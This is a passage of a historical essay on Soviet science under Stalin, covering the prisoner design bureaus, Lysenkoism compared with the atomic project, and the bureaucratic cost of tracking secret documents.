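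The artillery designers wore civilian clothes and went everywhere under escort. The guards were not allowed to enter secret proving grounds, so they waited outside the fence while the designers, who had been convicted of wrecking, went in to test the guns.

Free employees worked alongside the prisoners, mostly as junior technicians, copyists and cleaners. In Kazan they had to sign a promise to talk to the prisoners only about work. They could know a prisoner's first name and patronymic, but they were not allowed to ask for his surname.

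Families often knew less. When the wife and daughter of Lev Kallistov, an artillery officer, asked about his sentence, an official told them he had been exiled "without the right of correspondence". His wife knew this usually meant execution. Two years later, a worker from the factory where Kallistov was a prisoner risked his life to bring them a collection of pressed plants with a message from him.

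### The Pe-2 and the Tu-2

The NKVD divided the aircraft designers at Bolshevo into four teams. Petlyakov's team was to design a twin-engined high-altitude fighter, Dmitry Tomashevich's a single-engined fighter, and Vladimir Myasishchev's a high-altitude bomber. Tupolev's team got the hardest task, a four-engined dive bomber that could fly at 10,000 metres and dive steeply at 900 kilometres an hour.

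Tupolev's engineers agreed that such an aircraft was virtually impossible to build and argued for two engines instead. They got their way in the autumn of 1939, after German dive bombers had shown in Poland what smaller aircraft could do. According to VVS Air War, the new order was for a fast twin-engined dive bomber that could work by day or night. The prisoners flew a prototype about fifteen months later. The air force formally adopted it as the Tu-2 in March 1942, but the version for mass production did not fly until August 1943.

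The Tu-2 was a good aeroplane. It could carry 3,000 kilograms of bombs and reach 528 kilometres an hour, and the crews who flew the first few liked it. The team designed it quickly once they had a sensible specification. The main delays came earlier, when the police wanted the wrong aircraft, and later, in getting the bomber into production at the evacuated factories. Tupolev's team would probably have faced the later delay as free men too. The earlier one seems more likely to have come from having the police as a customer, although free designers also had ministers who asked for the impossible.

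Petlyakov's project had a greater effect on the war. His prison bureau set out to design a high-altitude fighter, which became the Pe-2 light bomber, one of the Soviet Union's most important wartime aircraft. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them.

### Engines and powder at Kazan

The Kazan engine bureau worked on ordinary aircraft engines and rockets. One group improved the VK-105PF, a piston engine used in fighters and the Pe-2. The prisoners reduced its fuel consumption and got it to run on lower-grade fuel by injecting water, which was useful because the air force was short of high-grade fuel. In flight tests, these changes made the aircraft 30 to 40 kilometres an hour faster.

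Glushko's group built a booster rocket called the RD-1. From January 1943 Korolev led the team that fitted it to a Pe-2 and flew it that year. A fighter with the same kind of booster later reached 805 kilometres an hour in tests. The factory kept making the boosters until January 1946, as a stopgap while the country had no turbojets in production.

The chemists at Kazan's gunpowder works urgently needed to replace the Katyusha's propellant. The rockets used ballistite, a powder containing nitroglycerine, and the only factory that supplied it was in Ukraine, which the Germans had overrun. Before the war the rockets had used pyroxylin powder, which was safer to make but burned unevenly and could go out in the cold. In December 1941 the twenty or so prisoners of OTB-40 produced two pyroxylin powders that passed their trials, and the works started making them. Over the next two years the same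 chemists developed a simpler and more consistent version.

Alexander Bakaev, who headed the Perm powder bureau, and his fellow prisoner David Galperin kept ballistite in production by finding a replacement for centralite, a scarce ingredient. The bureau also developed a continuous screw press that let the factory make rocket charges twice as fast.

Prisoners at the Kazan works contributed recipes and processes, and the recipes mattered a great deal in the winter of 1941. Local historians credit these bureaus with the output of the whole factory, where thousands of free people also worked. Nuriev and Usmanova report that during the war the factory sent the front a million charges for Katyusha rockets, 23 million for mortars and 3.9 billion for rifle cartridges. It would have made many of the rifle charges anyway, since the prisoners' main contribution to them was a way to blend American powder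 with Soviet powder.

### The police's own tally

The Fourth Special Department's account of its work from 1939 to 1944 appears in the third volume of *The History of the Stalinist Gulag*, a Russian collection of archival documents. Shevyrin finds dozens of inventions in the account, including aircraft, engines, guns, submarines, patrol boats, radio sets and a night-vision device. He also cites its figure of 156 specialists whom the state had released.

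Lateral Magazine describes a police report, quite possibly the same one, that lists twenty completed weapons projects, twelve of which went into mass production. The magazine calls this an extraordinarily high percentage, but it is impossible to interpret without knowing how the police chose the twenty. If they left out projects that had stalled, the overall success rate was lower. The bureaus also did a lot of work improving existing designs, and an improved version of an existing gun is much more likely to reach production than a new type of aircraft.

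The department's officers had reasons to make the list look good. They were reporting on their own work to the leaders who decided whether the department would continue, and three of its people were being considered for a Stalin Prize for their work in 1943. Valentin Kravchenko, the head of the department, praised Glushko's rocket group for solving problems for which nobody had a comparable working design. The aviation ministry described the rocket-boosted Pe-2 as a first in aviation, achieved without any outside experience. Putting a booster on a bomber was a new problem, but the officials made it sound as if nobody had flown with a rocket before, when Korolev's rocket glider had already flown in 1940.

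Some of the exaggeration may have been meant to help the prisoners. In July 1947 the interior minister, the armaments minister and several commanders asked Stalin to reward the artillery bureau and release its best prisoners. They credited it with 23 major projects and more than 60 research studies in ten years, a count that doesn't show how many weapons were adopted. Anyone who wanted these men freed had a reason to count generously. But the signatories included the heads of the artillery and the navy, who had to use the weapons and had less to gain from flattering the police. Their support is better evidence that the guns were good than the department's own list.

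### A prison bureau against a free one

The best direct comparison between prisoners and free designers comes from the Motovilikha gun factory in Perm. The factory already had its own design bureau under Sergei Gurenko when the prisoners of OKB-172 arrived in July 1942. Both bureaus then worked on a more powerful 45-millimetre anti-tank gun. In trials the prisoners' M-42 grouped its shots more tightly than the free bureau's M-6, and the army received the prisoners' gun. The prisoners also did better when both bureaus tried to make a 152-millimetre gun more powerful.

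However, Gurenko's bureau was a weak competitor. Thirteen of its own designers complained that it had put no new gun into mass production since 1940, and that most of its other designs from 1941 and 1942 had failed their trials or taken too long to fix. They may have been trying to get rid of their boss, but the prisoners had hardly beaten the best free bureau in the country. The prisoners also had the advantage of numbers, since the police had gathered about 150 of them from artillery offices and factories elsewhere.

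Shevyrin works for a museum that commemorates political prisoners and wants readers to know what they achieved, which is a good reason to check his praise. But the trial results come from factory documents in the local party archive. The prisoners' gun does seem to have been better, though it is harder to say that this was because they were prisoners.

### Fear, supplies and talent

One explanation is that prisoners worked hard because they were afraid and wanted to go home. Lev Kopelev, a writer imprisoned at the Marfino bureau outside Moscow, described how interrogators beat a man until he felt he was nothing. A bureau then gave him a warm room, a mattress with a sheet and people who were polite to him, and all he had to do was invent things. Some prisoners won their freedom by finishing a project. The state amnestied the Kazan powder group in August 1943, and Galperin got his release,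 a clean record and a medal on the same day.

But prisoners could see that good work, though it helped, did not guarantee release. Mikhail Tsirulnikov, the leading designer at OKB-172, got out in 1943 because the armaments minister asked for him, while his colleagues stayed in prison. E. I. Briskin, once chief engineer of Perm's aircraft-engine factory, worked on new engines during the war, served all ten years of his sentence and was then exiled indefinitely to Kazakhstan. In June 1945 the director of the Kazan engine factory was still asking the authorities to free seven prisoners who had improved the VK-105PF.

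Fear is an even weaker explanation, because free engineers were afraid too. Gurenko's designers had seen the same arrests as everyone else and still produced very little. Tupolev's team had every reason to please the police but rejected the aircraft the police had asked for.

Privileged conditions probably helped more. The prisoners had decent food while much of the country was hungry, and free staff did their routine work. The police could search the whole camp system for a particular kind of engineer, as they did when they set up the Kazan engine bureau. They could also lend prisoners out, and once sent two from Kazan to a nearby shipyard, where the pair designed a coupling that let worn-out aircraft engines drive boats. A free factory director would have had more trouble getting specialists. But the bureaus depended on the workshops and test stands of ordinary factories, so their equipment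 was similar to what free engineers had.

The talent prisoners already had before their arrests best explains what the bureaus produced. Tupolev and Petlyakov had been leading aircraft designers for years. Bakaev had worked on ballistite since 1928, and the Katyusha's powder charge existed long before the war. Alexei Charomsky had already designed a promising aircraft diesel when the factory and the research institute began to blame each other for its defects. The police arrested him and several assistants, then put him in charge of a prison bureau to finish the same engine.

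Tsirulnikov fits this pattern less well. Before his arrest he was a military inspector who checked guns at a factory, and he became a leading designer in prison. The bureau may have given him a chance he would not otherwise have had.

Former prisoners remained productive after their release, which also suggests that imprisonment was not the reason for their productivity. Glushko's group continued to improve the RD-1. Galperin became chief engineer of the Perm powder factory, and Tsirulnikov became chief designer at a gun factory and later worked on an engine for an intercontinental missile. In Kazan, a research institute with free staff apparently replaced the powder bureau in about 1948, and many of its employees were the bureau's former prisoners.

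### How efficient were the bureaus?

An official in 1939 could have made a strong case for the bureaus. The state already held thousands of engineers, whose knowledge was useless in the camps, where many of them would soon die. By providing food, beds and guards, it could put them back to work on weapons the army badly needed. Twenty chemists could keep rocket launchers supplied after the loss of a major factory. Specialists from formerly competing institutions could work side by side, without the distraction of committees or promotion. A place in a bureau also saved some prisoners' lives.

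That argument leaves out the damage done by the arrests themselves. Nuriev and Usmanova describe how a shortage of trained engineers and workers led to accidents and missed targets, for which the police arrested the remaining engineers. The arrests worsened the shortage, and the police then returned some of the engineers to the factories as convicts. In April 1937 an explosion at the Kazan powder works killed five workers. The police arrested the supervisors and several workers, then much of the management, including the technical director, Nikolai Putimtsev. Four years later Putimtsev returned to the factory as chief engineer of its prison bureau, which made up for part of the loss the arrests had caused.

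The state had killed many people whose skills it needed. The historian Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the Gulag*, puts the executions between August 1937 and November 1938 at almost 700,000. The lists of victims include many highly qualified specialists and workers of the kind that the NKVD's own building projects constantly lacked. Other specialists died in the prison bureaus. In July 1943 an official told the prisoners of OTB-40 at lunch that the work was finished and they would all go free. Vladimir Shnegas, 67, a leading chemist there and the Kazan works' first technical director, collapsed and died almost at once. Nikolai Fride, an artillery specialist, died in the Kresty prison in Leningrad in 1946.

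Survivors lost years before they began design work. The police arrested Kallistov in 1937, broke his hand and ribs, and waited until 1940 to sentence him and send him to a bureau. Georgy Zhukov, the technical head of an oxygen plant, spent two years in camps and then worked on artillery, which made poor use of his expertise. In July 1941, amid the confusion of the evacuation, the artillery bureau's prisoners set off for Kazan but ended up in Tomsk, in Siberia. They reached the Perm gun factory a year later. After the war Kallistov, who had spent years improving guns, worked in a sickle factory until the police arrested him again in 1948 and exiled him to Siberia.

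Police control also hindered cooperation between the two Perm bureaus, whose chief designers, Gurenko and Tsirulnikov, wanted to share their work instead of competing. Gurenko once spent three hours at OKB-172 trying to persuade its deputy head, Samarsky, to let the bureaus work together. Tsirulnikov immediately supported the idea, and Samarsky sent him out of the room. The police colonel in charge later confirmed the refusal.

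The bureaus may even have encouraged more arrests, as Siddiqi argues in an archival study of them in *Kritika* 16, no. 3 (Summer 2015). According to the summary of this argument in David-Fox's *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016), the police had the illusion that forced labour cost nothing, which led them to target people in useful professions. They arrested geologists, for example, to "recruit" them for mining. Khlevnyuk, however, finds no document in which police leaders proposed arrests to fill a shortage of prisoners, and no link between the Great Terror and the skills that the police needed. Both could be right. Nobody planned the mass executions to obtain engineers, but a local police chief who needed a geologist could have chosen one to arrest without anyone proposing a national policy. If that happened often, the belief that prison research was cheap endangered free research.

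It is less clear that imprisonment made designers cautious. They had good reason to be, since a failed test could bring a new charge of wrecking, and much of their work did consist of modest changes to existing guns and engines. One project for a powerful bomber engine joined two existing engines together. But a country at war needs quick improvements, and free bureaus were making them too. Glushko's work on rockets was not cautious. They exploded several times in flight, and leaking pipes caught fire. After an accident on the ground in August 1944, his team traced the fault to an unreliable electrical ignition and replaced it with a fuel that ignited by itself. This was a sound response to failure, but the main designers were free by then, as their release had been ordered a month earlier.

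## Genetics and nuclear physics under the same regime

Soviet genetics collapsed in the same years that Soviet physicists built an atomic bomb. Scientists in both fields answered to Stalin and worked under the same secret police, and party philosophers had attacked theories in both fields as false. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of ideological control from those of arrest and secrecy, which affected both. But the comparison covers only two fields, which differed in many ways besides their fates.

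### What Lysenko claimed

Lysenko made his name in the late 1920s with vernalisation, soaking and chilling winter wheat seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. Plant scientists already knew that cold affects when wheat flowers. Lysenko later claimed that this treatment could also change heredity, so that the descendants of winter wheat would be spring wheat. He thought the whole organism absorbed the conditions it lived in and passed the resulting changes on to its offspring. He denied that chromosomes carried genes, and he called his doctrine Michurinist biology, after the plant breeder Ivan Michurin.

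Geneticists had strong evidence against Lysenko. When breeders cross plants and count the offspring, traits such as seed colour reappear in regular proportions, and by the 1930s researchers could match many traits to positions on particular chromosomes. Lysenko relied on small trials without proper controls, which can easily mislead. If a sack of winter wheat contains a few seeds of a spring variety, a farmer who sows it in spring will get most of his harvest from those plants. The next year's crop will look as if winter wheat has turned into spring wheat, when the farmer has only selected the spring variety.

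Breeding a new variety of wheat normally took ten years or more, and Lysenko offered to do it in less than three. The government had just thrown Soviet farming into chaos by forcing peasants into collective farms, so it had an obvious reason to listen to him.

### Vavilov and the August session

Lysenko's most eminent opponent was Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's largest seed collections in Leningrad. The secret police arrested him in August 1940, and a court condemned him to death for wrecking and spying. The state later reduced the sentence to twenty years, but he starved to death in prison in 1943. Two years later his brother Sergei, a physicist, became president of the Academy of Sciences.

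Writers often use the brothers Nikolai and Sergei Vavilov to stand for genetics and physics. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks they better represent two periods. Nikolai rose as a radical in the 1920s, and Sergei as a cautious administrator under high Stalinism. The police had killed physicists too, so Nikolai's death alone cannot explain why genetics collapsed.

The geneticists almost recovered in 1948. Early that year the party's propaganda department, Agitprop, invited scholars to hold "creative disputes", and geneticists used the invitation to attack Lysenko's near-monopoly. The Academy's ruling presidium, under Sergei Vavilov, approved a new genetics institute outside Lysenko's control. In April Yuri Zhdanov, who supervised science for the party and whose father was one of Stalin's chief lieutenants, publicly joined the critics.

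Lysenko complained about the younger Zhdanov in a letter to Stalin, who took Lysenko's side, and Zhdanov had to recant. Lysenko was president of the Agricultural Academy, a separate body, and he arranged for it to meet that August. He kept the preparations so quiet that most of his critics did not attend. Stalin edited Lysenko's main report himself and corrected its politics, because Lysenko had written a great deal about class. Lysenko then told the session that the Central Committee had approved the report. Kojevnikov explains that the meeting followed the rules of a party congress, after which the losing side could no longer argue.

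Later that month the presidium of the Academy of Sciences met to criticise itself. Leon Orbeli, the head of its biology division, failed to convince the audience that he was sorry and lost his post. Sergei Vavilov proposed replacing him with Aleksandr Oparin, a fairly neutral biochemist, which kept Lysenko out of the job. Universities dismissed geneticists, and officials closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks.

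Historians disagree about why Stalin backed Lysenko. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), emphasises the Cold War, which made a home-grown biology attractive and an international one suspect. Pollock, in *Stalin and the Soviet Science Wars*, takes Stalin's interest in the science more seriously and argues that he wanted to show that scientific truth and party doctrine supported each other. Loren Graham has long argued that Marxist philosophy did not require Lysenkoism, and he has described serious Soviet attempts to reconcile the same philosophy with modern physics. Kojevnikov puts more weight on the scientists' own manoeuvres. The events of that spring support him at least in part, because Lysenko's doctrine came so close to losing that neither Marxism nor the Cold War can have made its victory inevitable.

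### What genetics lost

Popular histories often report that more than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or their freedom under Lysenko, but this total is a poor measure of lost research because it counts a lecturer's dismissal the same as Vavilov's death. The gap in training probably did more lasting harm. Soviet students could learn very little genetics from 1948 until October 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev, Lysenko's last protector, fell from power. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA during that gap, in 1953. Lysenko lost his genetics institute in 1965, but the field had to start again with ageing survivors and students who had missed the subject altogether.

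The loss to agriculture is harder to estimate, because collectivisation, war and a shortage of fertiliser also reduced harvests. The delay in adopting hybrid maize is one example. Breeders produce hybrid maize by inbreeding separate lines for several generations and then crossing them, a method that Lysenko and his followers rejected. Most American maize was hybrid by the end of the Second World War, but the Soviet Union took up hybrid seed on a large scale only in the mid-1950s. Lysenko also believed that plants of the same species did not compete, and on his advice foresters planted oaks in tight clusters to shelter the southern steppe, where a great many died.

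Military biology eventually suffered too. In the early 1970s, Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that their weapons programme needed the same techniques. They set up a large secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It needed molecular geneticists, whom Soviet universities had been training freely for less than ten years. By the state's own standards, the programme's late start was a loss of capability.

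### The physics conference that never met

Lysenko's success in August 1948 encouraged people in other fields to imitate him. Soviet physics also had two hostile camps, though Kojevnikov finds that they fought mainly over institutions. The leading physicists controlled the physics division of the Academy of Sciences. Professors at Moscow University resented the Academy's hold on journals, privileges and money, and the academicians accused the university of sheltering bad science. After Lysenko's success, the university side saw a chance to challenge the academicians.

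That November Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, and Sergei Vavilov drafted a request for a national conference on physics. They complained that physicists were not criticising "idealism", the Marxist term for any theory that made reality depend on the mind. Quantum mechanics was easy to accuse of this, because in Niels Bohr's interpretation what a physicist can know about a particle depends on how he measures it. The party's Secretariat set the conference for 21 to 26 March 1949.

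The organising committee rehearsed the conference for three months in 41 sessions. According to its own records, the university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. Speakers searched physicists' books for idealism. From late January they also looked for "cosmopolitans", as part of a campaign aimed largely at Jews. By mid-March the committee had approved nearly all the speeches and drafted a resolution. In it, the committee accused Kapitsa of cosmopolitanism, and Landau and Abram Ioffe, the founder of the Leningrad school of physics, of grovelling to the West.

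The conference would have hurt these men, but nobody on the committee attacked quantum mechanics itself. Kojevnikov thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory. The physicists were therefore never in quite the same danger as the geneticists, whose entire subject Lysenko wanted to abolish.

Physicists later gave a simple explanation for why the conference never opened. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, supposedly warned Beria that the conference would wreck work on the bomb. In the version in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), The American Spectator's review of David Holloway's history of the project, Stalin cancelled it and told Beria to "leave them in peace". Landau called the survival of Soviet physics the first successful case of nuclear deterrence, according to The Independent's *Obituary* of the bomb designer Yuli Khariton.

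The party's files contain a duller story. On 9 April 1949 the Secretariat considered a proposal from Kaftanov to hold the conference on 10 May instead. Dmitry Shepilov, the head of Agitprop, noted that the meeting was badly prepared and should wait, but he gave no new date. The Secretariat approved his wording, apparently without much thought, and the conference never took place. Sergei Vavilov had not signed Kaftanov's proposal but was apparently in the room that day on other business. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue but finds no evidence that Stalin or Beria was involved, and he points out that Kurchatov had not yet proved he could build a bomb.

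Holloway accepts the physicists' story, while other historians have suggested that officials feared for security, or that the Academy's physicists had begun to win the argument in committee. A reviewer of Pollock's book in International Socialism reports that Pollock's archival records give no exact reason for the cancellation, but thinks the bomb was obviously behind it. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues more broadly that physicists used their nuclear work as protection throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and that this saved them from the fate of biology.

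Kojevnikov is right that no document supports the famous telephone conversation, but his own evidence suggests that the bomb gave physicists some protection even if the call never happened. He reports that the committee's critics left people on the atomic project alone, although this cannot have been a strict rule, since the resolution named Landau, who was doing calculations for the bomb. An official who knew how badly Stalin wanted the bomb could see without being told that a public attack on physicists was risky.

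Pechenkin finds that the ideological attacks on physics and chemistry destroyed far less research than Lysenkoism did, but that they encouraged conformism and narrowed what people were willing to study.

### How Beria ran the atomic project

Stalin ordered a small uranium project in September 1942, and Kurchatov soon took charge of it. Two years later Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the work was still "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin responded to Hiroshima by setting up a special committee of nine under Beria on 20 August 1945, with Kurchatov and Kapitsa as its only scientists. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense, as Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

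Kapitsa left the committee after only a few months. Late in 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria knew no physics and was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, saying it was useful advice and not a denunciation. In August 1946 he lost his institute. Nuremberg.media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) describes what followed as house arrest and says Stalin kept the conditions mild. Criticising Beria had limited the work of one of the best experimenters in low-temperature physics.

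Beria's ignorance made him suspicious. When the first experimental reactor started up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was working. On another visit, the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov showed him some plutonium, and Beria asked how he knew what it was. Aleksandrov invited him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it.

At a banquet, one of Beria's representatives in the nuclear plants told Khariton, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, that he received many letters denouncing him but believed none of them. Khariton was Jewish, had taken his doctorate in Cambridge, and had a mother living in Jerusalem, and a much more junior engineer could have lost his clearance for less. A personnel report complained that Khariton cared too much about people's professional qualifications and too little about their politics.

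Beria let politically suspect scientists stay while he needed them. When party inspectors targeted Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Khariton's laboratory who had openly defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that the project could not spare him. Beria asked whether Altshuler was really needed and then left him alone. Holloway thinks Beria protected Jewish scientists for the same practical reason and would have stopped if they were no longer useful.

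The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that Beria had a list ready of leading scientists to arrest if the first test failed. In 2018 Holloway doubted that the list had existed, since nobody had ever found it. The rumour is good evidence of what the scientists feared, even if it was false. It is much harder to tell whether fear made them work faster, because they also had almost unlimited money and many believed that their country needed the bomb.

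### Spies, German specialists and prisoners

In October 1941, Soviet agents obtained the MAUD report, a British study that judged an atomic bomb feasible, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. Beria suspected that the British had planted it, though there were other reasons to ignore a weapon that would take years to build, as the German army was approaching the capital. Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later and recognised it as the work of very good physicists.

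The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, who supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly. They still had to check everything because they could not be certain that Fuchs was reliable.

Because of secrecy, most of their colleagues did not know the source. Kurchatov locked the papers in his desk and handed out problems. He so often knew which approach would work that he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Hargittai describes the work as frustrating for physicists who had to produce prescribed solutions and could not use their own ideas.

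The same compartmentalisation may have helped the hydrogen bomb project. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design, and the project's leaders showed it to a group under Yakov Zeldovich but not to a second group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. The American design turned out to be misleading. Sakharov came up with a different design of alternating layers, which his colleagues tested successfully in August 1953. He might have thought of it anyway, but he had no American design to distract him.

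The Soviet Union also took German specialists and uranium. Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first reactor. The CIA's secret *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) concluded that the metallurgist Nikolaus Riehl and his team had probably sped up the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. It found no sign that the Germans had contributed directly to the bomb's design or to the reactors that made its plutonium.

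The Germans worked under constant guard, often in parallel with Soviet teams that saw the Germans' results but rarely shared their own. The CIA thought the Germans could have contributed a lot more inside the military programme, but that the Soviet authorities kept them out because they considered the security risk too great. Secrecy therefore deprived the programme of useful help, though any country would have hesitated to put recent enemies to work on its most secret weapon.

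Prisoners mined uranium and built the plants. At the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry had only 500 workers, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, and no one was volunteering to join. That December Stalin handed uranium mining to the secret police, who picked convicts with experience of mining and chemistry. By the end of 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were at the site in the Urals where the first plutonium reactor was under construction. When some prisoners finished their sentences at the weapons laboratory, the state decided they knew too much to go home and sent them to a camp region in the far north-east.

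In The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Medvedev suggests that forced labour may explain the project's speed better than espionage does. He writes of millions of prisoners, which looks too high. According to official figures cited by Holloway, the entire project involved a little over 600,000 people in 1951, including free workers and some 200,000 people in Eastern Europe. But Medvedev is right that a history limited to physicists and spies leaves out most of the people who did the work.

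The first bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 with a force of about 20 kilotons. American officials were shocked that it came so soon, but Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947. Scarce uranium and trouble producing plutonium explain much of the delay, and Holloway thinks Kurchatov had been too optimistic. These dates give no evidence that police supervision slowed the work. Peierls notes that the crash programme took about four years, roughly as long as the American one. The Soviet team had the benefit of stolen plans and knew that a bomb would work, but it was working in a country ruined by the war.

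### Cybernetics and computers

The state treated computing differently from both genetics and nuclear physics, condemning the theory while paying for the machines. From about 1950, Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois invention. A 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience.

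Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev built a working electronic computer by the end of 1951, and larger ones soon followed in Moscow. According to Peierls, a powerful Soviet computer helped with the calculations for the hydrogen bomb tested in November 1955. Engineers could do this work without defending cybernetics, so long as they described their machines as tools for arithmetic. In 1955 Anatoly Kitov, a computer specialist at the defence ministry, and two mathematicians published a defence of cybernetics in the country's main philosophical journal. Within a few years the party was praising the subject.

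The attacks probably did more harm to people who wanted to apply these ideas to biology or economics, where nobody expected the work to produce a weapon. But no one in computing had Lysenko's power to close institutes, and the campaign was short.

### Why physics survived

Beria, a policeman by background, could not follow the calculations behind the bomb, but he could see whether it exploded. Immediately after the test of August 1949, he drove to find a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked him whether it had looked the same. Lysenko never faced such a definite test. Harvests depend on weather, soil and how well people run the farm, and managers had good reason to report success with a method that Moscow favoured. By the time one of his methods had plainly failed, he could be promoting another.

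However, the Soviet test does not explain why the conference was cancelled, because the Secretariat had shelved it more than four months before the test. If a visible demonstration of the bomb protected physicists, the important one was Hiroshima, which had already convinced Stalin that the physics worked. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* describes how, even before Hiroshima, secret reports of the British and American projects led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear experts.

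Geneticists could also point to an American success, hybrid maize. But maize yields rose over many years, while farmers were also buying better machinery and fertiliser, and hybrid maize did not threaten Stalin as the American bomb did.

Urgent need also cannot explain the difference by itself. The Soviet Union had gone through a famine the year before the August session, so Stalin needed food at least as badly as he needed a bomb. He backed Lysenko partly because he expected him to provide that food. A leader who urgently needs results may protect the people who can deliver them, but may also believe someone who promises them faster.

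Peierls believed that physics survived because it had brave men such as Ioffe, Yakov Frenkel and Igor Tamm, and lacked an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. But Nikolai Vavilov's bravery led to his death, and several physicists at Moscow University seem to have been ambitious enough to do what Lysenko did. Unlike them, Lysenko ran his own academy, which could call a meeting and pass a resolution before the Academy of Sciences could react.

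The outcome in linguistics is hard to explain by military need or experimental evidence. In June 1950 Stalin rejected Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine on language", a home-grown theory with revolutionary credentials, in favour of the traditional comparative linguistics that scholars used abroad. Comparative linguistics had no military use, and no experiment had discredited Marr's theory. Kojevnikov therefore thinks that these campaigns followed fixed rules but their outcomes were not decided in advance, and that the physicists escaped through skill or luck.

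This explanation fits the 1949 conference well but physics as a whole less well. Luck may have decided who kept his post, but Stalin was very unlikely to let anyone close the laboratories that were making his bomb. Vizgin's idea of a nuclear shield better explains why the science survived, and Kojevnikov's account of institutional quarrels explains more about which physicists suffered.

The atomic project even sheltered some genetics, which is strong evidence that usefulness mattered. Its research centre at Sungul in the Urals studied how radiation affects living things. According to the CIA, the centre's first director was Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, the kind of geneticist Lysenko denounced. The secret police had brought him there as a prisoner. He stayed until 1955, seven years after the August session, while geneticists who had never been arrested were looking for other work.

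## What the paperwork and vetting of secrecy cost

Most Soviet scientists were never arrested, and the party left most scientific theories alone. But everyone in secret work had to account for the papers they handled, and promotion usually depended on passing the secret police's checks. Harrison's archival research is the best evidence of this burden. Most of his evidence comes from police offices and labour camps because he found no comparable records for a laboratory. However, the rules for handling secret papers were the same everywhere.

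### The life of a secret document

On 6 February 1965 a typist called Kuzina, who worked for the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, typed a top-secret report on how people had reacted to Khrushchev's fall. Harrison uses it to show how a secret document was created. There were two copies, one of which went to Moscow and the other into file 236. A note on the back of the last page gave the typist's name, the date, the officer responsible and where each copy was going.

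From then on, whenever a document moved, the sending and receiving offices each recorded it in a ledger. In important offices the staff counted all their secret papers on the first of every month, and at least two people signed the result. A new head of an office checked all the papers again with his predecessor, because he would have to answer for anything missing. When a document was no longer useful, officers sent it to an archive or burned it and signed a certificate.

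Each step usually took a few minutes, but a mistake could take much longer to deal with. An official who found a page missing when he opened a packet had to call in colleagues and write a sworn statement, or he might be blamed. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet sent a secret telegram to a factory manager who was away, so the town's party secretary kept it for him. Five years later someone asked where it was. The investigation took another two years and reached Stalin's chief of staff, but nobody could establish who had lost the telegram.

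Missing papers could also give the state a pretext for getting rid of someone. In 1949 inspectors found that Gosplan, the state planning agency, had lost many secret documents. Its secret department had recorded 33 of them as burned, but they turned up in an official's home. Stalin had already lost confidence in Gosplan's chief, Nikolai Voznesensky, and the state later executed him for treason. Harrison considers this outcome exceptional, as most officials who lost papers got a reprimand.

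### Why the records were secret too

In the winter of 1956–57 the KGB checked the Supreme Court's list of its own secrets. It removed a few items and downgraded others, but added all correspondence about the handling of secret files.

Under Soviet principle, the existence of a secret was itself secret. The ledgers that tracked secret documents showed which documents existed, who had written them and who held them, so the ledgers also had to be kept secret and tracked. An inventory listed the ledgers, and the next inventory listed the previous one. When an office in the Lithuanian KGB's counter-intelligence branch changed hands in June 1965, two lieutenants signed for 1,400 pages of files and 2,600 pages of ledgers. Their six-page list was also secret, so their successors would have to account for it too.

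Harrison compares this work to a turnover tax, which a government collects every time goods change hands. This tax took officials' working time instead of money, and all of that time was spent on collecting the tax. A laboratory that sent a secret test report to five institutes would have needed five entries in its own ledger, and each institute would have needed one in its own.

Tracking the ledgers themselves adds further paperwork. Suppose every page in an office, including the ledgers, needs a fraction *s* of a page to keep track of it. If the office produces *D* pages of ordinary work and *T* pages in total, then *T* = *D* + *sT*, which gives *T* = *D*/(1 − *s*). With *s* at one third, the total is 1.5 times the ordinary work, so a hundred pages of reports and letters become 150. About 33 of the extra pages track the original hundred, and the other 17 track the tracking pages. This split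 assumes that a ledger needs as much tracking as a report, which Harrison could not check because the archive's catalogue does not separate the two.

### One file in three

Harrison measured the real share with a digital catalogue of Lithuanian KGB files on microfilm at the Hoover Institution in California. The catalogue describes each file separately, so he could sort them by keyword. He left out case files on individuals and counted the files that officers produced in running the KGB.

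| Years in which officers opened the files | Management files | Share that tracked secret papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 1953 | 1,992 | 8 percent |
| 1954 to 1982 | 1,003 | 34 percent |
| 1983 to 1991 | 438 | 71 percent |

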